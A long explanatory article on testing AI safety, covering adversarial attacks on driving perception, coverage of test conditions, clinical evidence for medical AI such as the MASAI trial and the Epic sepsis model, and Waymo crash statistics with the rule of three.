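Training relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that tells the training program how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same mathematics gives a gradient for the input, which tells an attacker how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker leaves the weights alone and moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error. For small changes,

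change in error ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is the gradient for that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest total is ε Σ|gᵢ|, because every pixel pushes the same way. In random noise of the same strength, about half the pixels push one way and half the other, and they mostly cancel. For a million pixels of equal influence, the chosen change has about √1,000,000 = 1,000 times the effect of typical noise. A network can therefore withstand visible noise and still fail on a change too faint for a person to see. Ruling out every such change near an image requires a mathematical proof, since random tests are very unlikely to hit on one.

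On a street, an attacker normally can't edit the pixels inside a car's computer. A printed patch has to work from many distances and angles. The attacker also usually has to design it on a different network and hope that the car's network makes the same mistake.

### From a wrong output to a dangerous car

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In the broadest test since then, most attacks failed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs, and tried them on four recent production models from popular brands. Two of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.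 Both hid the stop sign from the same car model, in all three runs. The team drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park and recorded whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so the experiment doesn't show whether any car would have failed to brake.

The researchers suggest that memory protects the cars. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it briefly, so an attacker would have to hide the sign whenever the car might detect it. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model without this feature resisted every attack, and the model that failed had it.

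Other parts of the car can also block an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Some patches made the network give false steering commands, but ordinary control software or a GPS-based rule overrode them. Attacks that made the car stop transferred more easily between programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and likewise concluded that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee that the vehicle will cause harm.

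In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle displaying changing patches drove ahead of a simulated car and diverted it to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. *AD²* (2026) found that attacking only some of the camera frames significantly degraded simulated driving. It also notes that researchers still rarely test attacks in a closed loop, where the car acts on its errors and those actions affect the situation it faces next.

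Lidar attacks have come closer to real driving. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to mislead the positioning software on real ground vehicles and caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three programs it tested. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) made objects vanish from the lidar data of a research vehicle travelling at 5 km/h on a private road, with a licensed driver on board. Researchers have misled sensors and software on real vehicles and taken over complete driving systems in simulation, but none of these experiments made a production car do something dangerous in traffic.

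### Counting the conditions in a test

A perception system may fail under a combination of conditions that it can handle separately. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated run with an altered stop sign and severe sun glare, in which the perception system did not produce reliable output in time for the vehicle to stop safely. Testers therefore need to know which combinations they have tried.

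Situation coverage measures this. Testers list the factors that matter, divide each into a few values, and count the share of combinations that appear in the test set. Suppose they choose these five factors:

- light: day, dusk, night, low sun
- weather: clear, rain, fog, snow
- road user: adult, child, cyclist, wheelchair user
- distance: four bands
- lens: clean, wet, dusty, scratched

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A test set of 50,000 images that includes only 256 of them has 25% coverage, and adding more images of the same 256 combinations would not raise it. Each additional four-value factor quadruples the total, so six factors give 4,096 and ten give more than a million.

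Covering every pair of values, such as fog with a child, takes fewer tests. The five factors have 160 such pairs, and 16 well-chosen tests can include them all. But those tests would probably miss a failure that occurs only with a child, dusk and a wet lens together.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies situation coverage to 22 things that can go wrong with a car's camera, from a loose mounting to electromagnetic interference. It sorts them into five groups and lists the combinations within each group. This gives 252 rows, and each row becomes a condition under which the detector must still work. Crossing the five groups with one another would give about 80.6 million. Most of the reduction therefore comes from leaving out combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens in low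 light, which drivers do encounter. The paper proposes this method but does not test a detector.

Filling in such a grid requires purpose-made data. *DRIVE-C* (2026) notes that widely used driving datasets do not systematically control the type and severity of image degradation, and adds controlled degradation to real footage. *FogDrive* (2026) provides about 660 simulated scenes, each in one clear version and three foggy ones with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. If a detector finds a cyclist in the clear version but misses her at 100 metres' visibility, testers know the fog caused the failure.

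High coverage doesn't mean that a system is safe. A combination of factors counts as covered after a single image, even if the detector got it wrong, and the grid leaves out any factor that nobody listed.

### Will more data solve this?

Optimists expect larger networks and more data to eliminate most of these failures. Some evidence supports them, since later and larger networks make far fewer errors on the 2019 corruption test than the networks of that time did. Developers can also generate as many foggy images as they need, and they can collect more examples of wheelchair users if a detector does badly on them.

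More data helps less against a shortcut, because another million X-rays from the same two hospitals would only make the hospital look like a more reliable sign of pneumonia. Developers need different data, and they have to know about the shortcut to choose the right data. Model size alone did not prevent the problem in the chest X-ray study either. The largest vision-language model, with 119 billion weights, changed its answers without regard to what the X-ray showed, while one with 4 billion did use the image. The models also differ in their training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size. No amount of training can recover a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image, though a second sensor such as radar might detect her.

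Scale will probably make many failures rarer, which improves safety but makes the remaining failures harder to find. If a network fails on one input in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it fails on one in a million, they need about 3 million, and a fleet that processes 10 million such inputs will still fail about ten times.

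## What do trials and hospital use show about medical AI?

Nobody can list in advance every way a neural network might fail on a new patient. The effects of drugs on the body are similarly too complicated to predict from theory alone, so researchers give drugs to people under controlled conditions and record the outcomes. They can test software the same way, and have done so for a few products.

### From old records to real patients

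Five kinds of study can provide evidence about a medical AI product. Those that measure effects on patients more directly tend to be slower and more expensive.

| Study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy: run the software on stored cases with known outcomes | It can tell ill from healthy in those records | Whether it uses a shortcut, and whether it works elsewhere |
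| Validation at other hospitals | Its accuracy survives a change of patients and equipment | Whether it works on live data |
| Silent running: use it on current patients but hide the output from staff | How often it would raise an alarm, how early, and how often correctly | What staff would do about the alarms |
| Randomised trial | Whether care with the software is better or worse than care without it | Rare harms, other settings, later versions |
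| Surveillance after release | Rare failures, and decline over time | Failures nobody reports, and whether the software caused a change |

Many products have only the kinds of evidence listed at the top of the table. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published research, notes that developers mostly validate devices on data that resemble the training data.

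Silent running, when the software makes predictions but staff can't see its alarms, is the last chance to measure accuracy before the alarms affect treatment. Once staff can see them, a doctor may respond to an alarm by treating an infection before it becomes dangerous. The patient then never develops the condition that the software predicted, so a useful alarm looks like a false one.

### Breast screening in Sweden

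In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with an arrangement that needs less of their time. A program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the program also helped the radiologists look for cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other.

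The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these cancers grew after the screening, and readers missed others that were already there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

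| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading should not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the published rates imply only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly.

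AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, or about one for every seven extra detections. The other six might have appeared years later, in which case the women gained time, or never have caused illness, in which case treatment did the women no good. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. A comparison of deaths would be more conclusive, but the trial's main outcome was interval cancers.

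The MASAI result also comes from only one version of the program, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and both versions gave it to about the same share of interval cancers. Because a score of 10 determines whether a second radiologist reads the scan, a clinic that updates the program also changes which women get two readers. MASAI did not test that change.

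### A diagnosis without a clinician

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, diagnoses patients without a clinician. Clinic staff photograph the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and the software detects whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial began. Existing clinic staff took the photographs for the software after four hours of training. Expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs, which a specialist centre used to make the reference diagnosis. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% (confidence interval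 81.8% to 91.2%) against a target of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7% against a target of 82.5%. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so the share of missed cases rose from 3% to about 13% in real clinics. The researchers attribute the difference to a stricter reference diagnosis, less skilled photography, and patients more like those a clinic normally sees.

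The main figures leave out 73 people. The software rejected the photographs of 33 as unreadable, and 10 of them had the disease, so a clinic must refer such patients rather than treat them as healthy. The other 40 had no complete reference diagnosis. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That is below the target, but the researchers say it would still have ruled out the level they had defined as inferior.

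The software also screens for only one disease. It did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that an ophthalmologist might have noticed. The trial measured accuracy and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the software saved anyone's sight. The research team had ties to IDx, the manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the product based on these results, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

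### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals adopted the best-known sepsis alarm before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it properly. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, not a neural network, but hospitals have to find out whether the alarms are right in either case.

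*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alarms in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

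University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) attributes the gap to two choices Epic made in developing the model. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that measure by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after the doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results from outside validations of the model ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

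Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version beat the first at every site, scoring a patient with sepsis above one without it 82% to 92% of the time. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the alarms saved lives.

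Even these figures may be too favourable, because the researchers counted a patient as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt staff to do both. Running the two versions side by side without showing staff the alarms would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for patient care and could not switch them off. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

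### One threshold, two hospitals

As the pneumonia example showed, even accurate software gives mostly false alarms where a condition is rare. The share of alarms that are right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Take software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it on 10,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

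| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 0.5% |
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 45 |
| False alarms | 900 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 4.3% |

At hospital A, about half of the alarms are for a patient who needs help. At hospital B, staff answer 22 false alarms for each correct one, so they may stop hurrying to respond.

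Hospital B could raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms that exhaust its staff, but the software would then miss more ill patients. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, then at a threshold high enough to make half the alarms correct, the software would detect only about 37% of ill patients, compared with 90% at hospital A's threshold.

Hospitals with similar rates of sepsis can still need different alarm thresholds. In the study of Epic's second version, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The two had similar rates of sepsis among the patients analysed (4.1% and 3.5%), and both had tuned the model on their own records. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's, it would have had more false alarms.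 The researchers suspect that the model does worse where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis after admission. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the first version, which performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A hospital with many sepsis cases therefore can't count on more reliable alarms.

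### What most devices have behind them

Few products have been tested in a randomised trial like MASAI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%), said there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and did not say for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised. About 97% of the devices reached the market by a route that relies on similarity to an existing product and doesn't necessarily require clinical testing.

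*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on links on FDA summary pages, so it may have missed some trials that started after clearance, but it would have to have missed hundreds for well-tested devices to be common.

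Manufacturers recall AI medical devices more often when no clinical validation has been reported, but it is unclear how much the lack of testing contributes. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, specialty and year of clearance. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

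A newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a study and 2.6% of those with one. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware, which can also fail mechanically or electrically. After adjusting for this and other differences, the team estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall in its first year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely.

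Recall counts are also an imperfect measure of danger. A manufacturer that looks hard for faults will find more to recall, and one that fixes an error in a routine software update may never appear in the count.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

General-purpose language models are harder to test than a mammography program because they can comment on almost any part of a consultation. The strongest trial so far, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), therefore measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, to check the officers' notes as they worked and show a green, yellow or red prompt.

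One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Such cases are encouraging, but they don't show how often the tool helps or misleads people.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group therefore did slightly worse before adjustment and better after it, and chance could explain either result. Reviewers judged that the tool had caused no serious adverse events.

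University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that the officers with AI wrote better notes and made better decisions. Better decisions may not change the failure rate much when treatment succeeds for about 98% of patients anyway. The trial gives fairly good evidence that this tool did not make short-term outcomes much worse in these clinics, but it could easily have missed a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

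### Clinicians make mistakes too

Clinicians working without AI also miss disease, and supporters of faster adoption argue that patients therefore suffer while researchers wait for trials. In MASAI, two radiologists working without AI found 73.8% of the cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in 31% of them, though such signs are easier to spot in hindsight. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases of diabetic retinopathy.

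Many patients also never see a specialist. Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States have eye examinations as often as they should. If half of patients attend and the ophthalmologist finds 73% of cases among them, the examinations detect about 37% of all cases. Software with 87% sensitivity would find more if at least 43% of patients took the test, which a primary care clinic might well achieve because patients are already there for other reasons. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%. Patients benefit from the extra diagnoses only if they then get treatment.

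Whether delay leads to deaths depends on the product. The objection has some force for MASAI's software, since screening 100,000 women without it would find about 140 fewer cancers, though nobody knows how many deaths would result. A Michigan hospital that had waited for the sepsis validation would have gone without alarms for 183 patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but it would also have avoided about 6,100 false alarms. In the Kenyan clinics, waiting would have made little measurable difference to treatment failure. All three products looked promising before independent researchers tested them, so early promise alone did not reliably show how much patients would lose by waiting.

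A hospital can also offer a product to some patients in a trial, rather than waiting or releasing it to everyone. In MASAI, about 53,000 women received AI-supported screening while the trial collected evidence. Enrolment took only 20 months, but the results on interval cancers came out more than three years after the last woman had enrolled, because missed cancers take time to appear. A hospital that wants to use exactly what a trial tested may therefore have to keep running old software.

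## Can miles driven show that a driverless car is safe enough?

Researchers can't easily assign road users at random to meet a driverless taxi or a human driver, as the MASAI trial assigned women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. Instead, they count a fleet's crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers in the same places. This works well for common events such as minor injuries, but deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet must drive a very large number of miles before researchers can learn anything about them from the comparison.

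### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that miles are independent of one another. The chance that a fleet drives n miles without a death is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

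By the statistical rule of three, a fleet that has driven 1 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per million miles (at 95% confidence), more than 270 times the rate for human drivers.

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. The required distance rises as the human rate falls. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the first six months, which would require 268 million.

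In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with the 2013 death rate and got 275 million miles. Driving day and night at 25 mph, 100 cars would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x, which falls to 0.2 at x ≈ 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

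Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, up from the 170.7 million it reported for the end of 2025. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but the 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, which it builds from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways (motorways). Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table shows the results for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta combined. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% confidence intervals. They are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, and they treat the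 human rate as exact.

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Anyone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first row has the widest range because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. The reduction in injury crashes varies from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and it also varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. The count includes crashes that the other driver caused, and the software can do less to prevent another vehicle from hitting a Waymo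 car from behind.

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed journals. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

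The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. For crashes of the kind that people report to police, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with a nonfatal injury, Waymo's rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two such crashes there.

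### Could the comparison be misleading?

Human drivers often don't report minor collisions, while Waymo has had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported 32%. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such adjustment.

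Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting by reading the description of every crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes and kept 64. The method is subjective, and the result depends heavily on it, since Waymo would look worse than human drivers if all 372 counted. But Waymo's rate would match the human one only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 crashes, nearly half of those they threw out.

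Differences in the roads driven are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to do less harm, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the cars drive. The researchers excluded freeways, but they could not adjust for speed limits because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these cities. Waymo's weighting by location probably corrects for part of the difference. None of its cities gets much snow, so the record contains no evidence about driving in snow.

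The Waymo was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so nobody inside it could have been hurt. This cannot explain the whole drop in injury crashes, because crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much, and airbags go off whether or not the seat is occupied.

Waymo supplies the mileage in all of these studies, including the independent one. But an error large enough to eliminate the IIHS result would be hard to hide, because Waymo would have had to report 50 million miles after driving only about 16 million.

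A more basic objection is that the average driver is a low standard, partly because many people drive old cars without modern safety equipment. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' view that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re study is some evidence against this, because Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than even drivers of recent models. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, since traffic counts do not record who was paying attention. Waymo's record therefore shows that its cars are safer than the average driver, but is only indirect evidence of how they compare with the competent and careful driver that British law uses as its standard.

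These biases could change the estimated reduction in injury crashes by several percentage points, perhaps more, but they are unlikely to turn an 80% reduction into an increase. On the surface streets of these cities, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. It was the only death in federal reports on Waymo between June 2025 and May 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate after 271.3 million miles at 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the US rate.

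One event instead of none raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. Waymo did not cause this crash in any ordinary sense, but leaving it out would be unfair to human drivers, whose record includes crashes that other people caused.

The national rate is also the wrong benchmark. It counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts its vehicles that were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure rises by one death, but two vehicles have been in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, Waymo would pass with one fatal crash but fail with two, because the upper bound on its rate would then be 2.3. Its count of about three serious or fatal crashes could include a second fatal one.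 The human figure also includes driving on much faster roads than Waymo mostly uses.

A conclusion that depends on a single crash and on the choice of benchmark is not firm. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because the same kinds of crash cause both, but it does not rule out a rare failure that usually kills.

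### Companies without published mileage

Tesla also runs robotaxis, but there is very little public information about their safety. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can work out how often their cars crash per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* lists Tesla among the companies that claim to be safer than human drivers, and reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and this one began too early to reveal much about how the cars perform. Tesla's driver assistance software has a longer history, but a human supervises it, so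 its crashes don't show how a car would perform alone.

Crash counts without mileage can mislead in either direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California this year up to 19 November. Waymo also runs by far the largest robotaxi fleet, so its share of crashes alone doesn't show that its cars are less safe. In the IIHS data, Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to police, compared with Waymo's 64. We can't tell which company's cars were safer without Cruise's mileage.

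*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types, such as the share that involve a turn across another car's path. This lets it cover every company that reports crashes, and it can show what a system is relatively bad at. But it can't show which company crashes more often, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type as another would have an identical mix.

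### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the school district in Austin documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, the car set off again while a student was crossing.

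Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The recall was a software update, which Waymo said every affected car had already received by November. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the update. The agency wants to determine whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

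That reply is encouraging but hard to evaluate. A citation requires someone to witness the violation and report it, and most schools were on holiday for more than two of those months. The rule of three applies here too, but n must be the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, not the number of miles driven. After 3,000 encounters without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be one in 1,000 encounters.

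Waymo's crash record could not have revealed the school bus problem. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, wrongly passes one in 100, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 violations. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would commit about 270 violations but injure an expected 0.27 children, too few to notice in Waymo's total of roughly 183 injury crashes. The law requires drivers to stop because the danger is rare and severe, and drivers can't judge it for themselves each time.

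Human drivers illegally pass school buses too, so a fair comparison would need their violation rate per bus. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, its violations would still come from a flaw that the whole fleet shares.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade says his car sped up past construction signs and lights while police chased it, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area.

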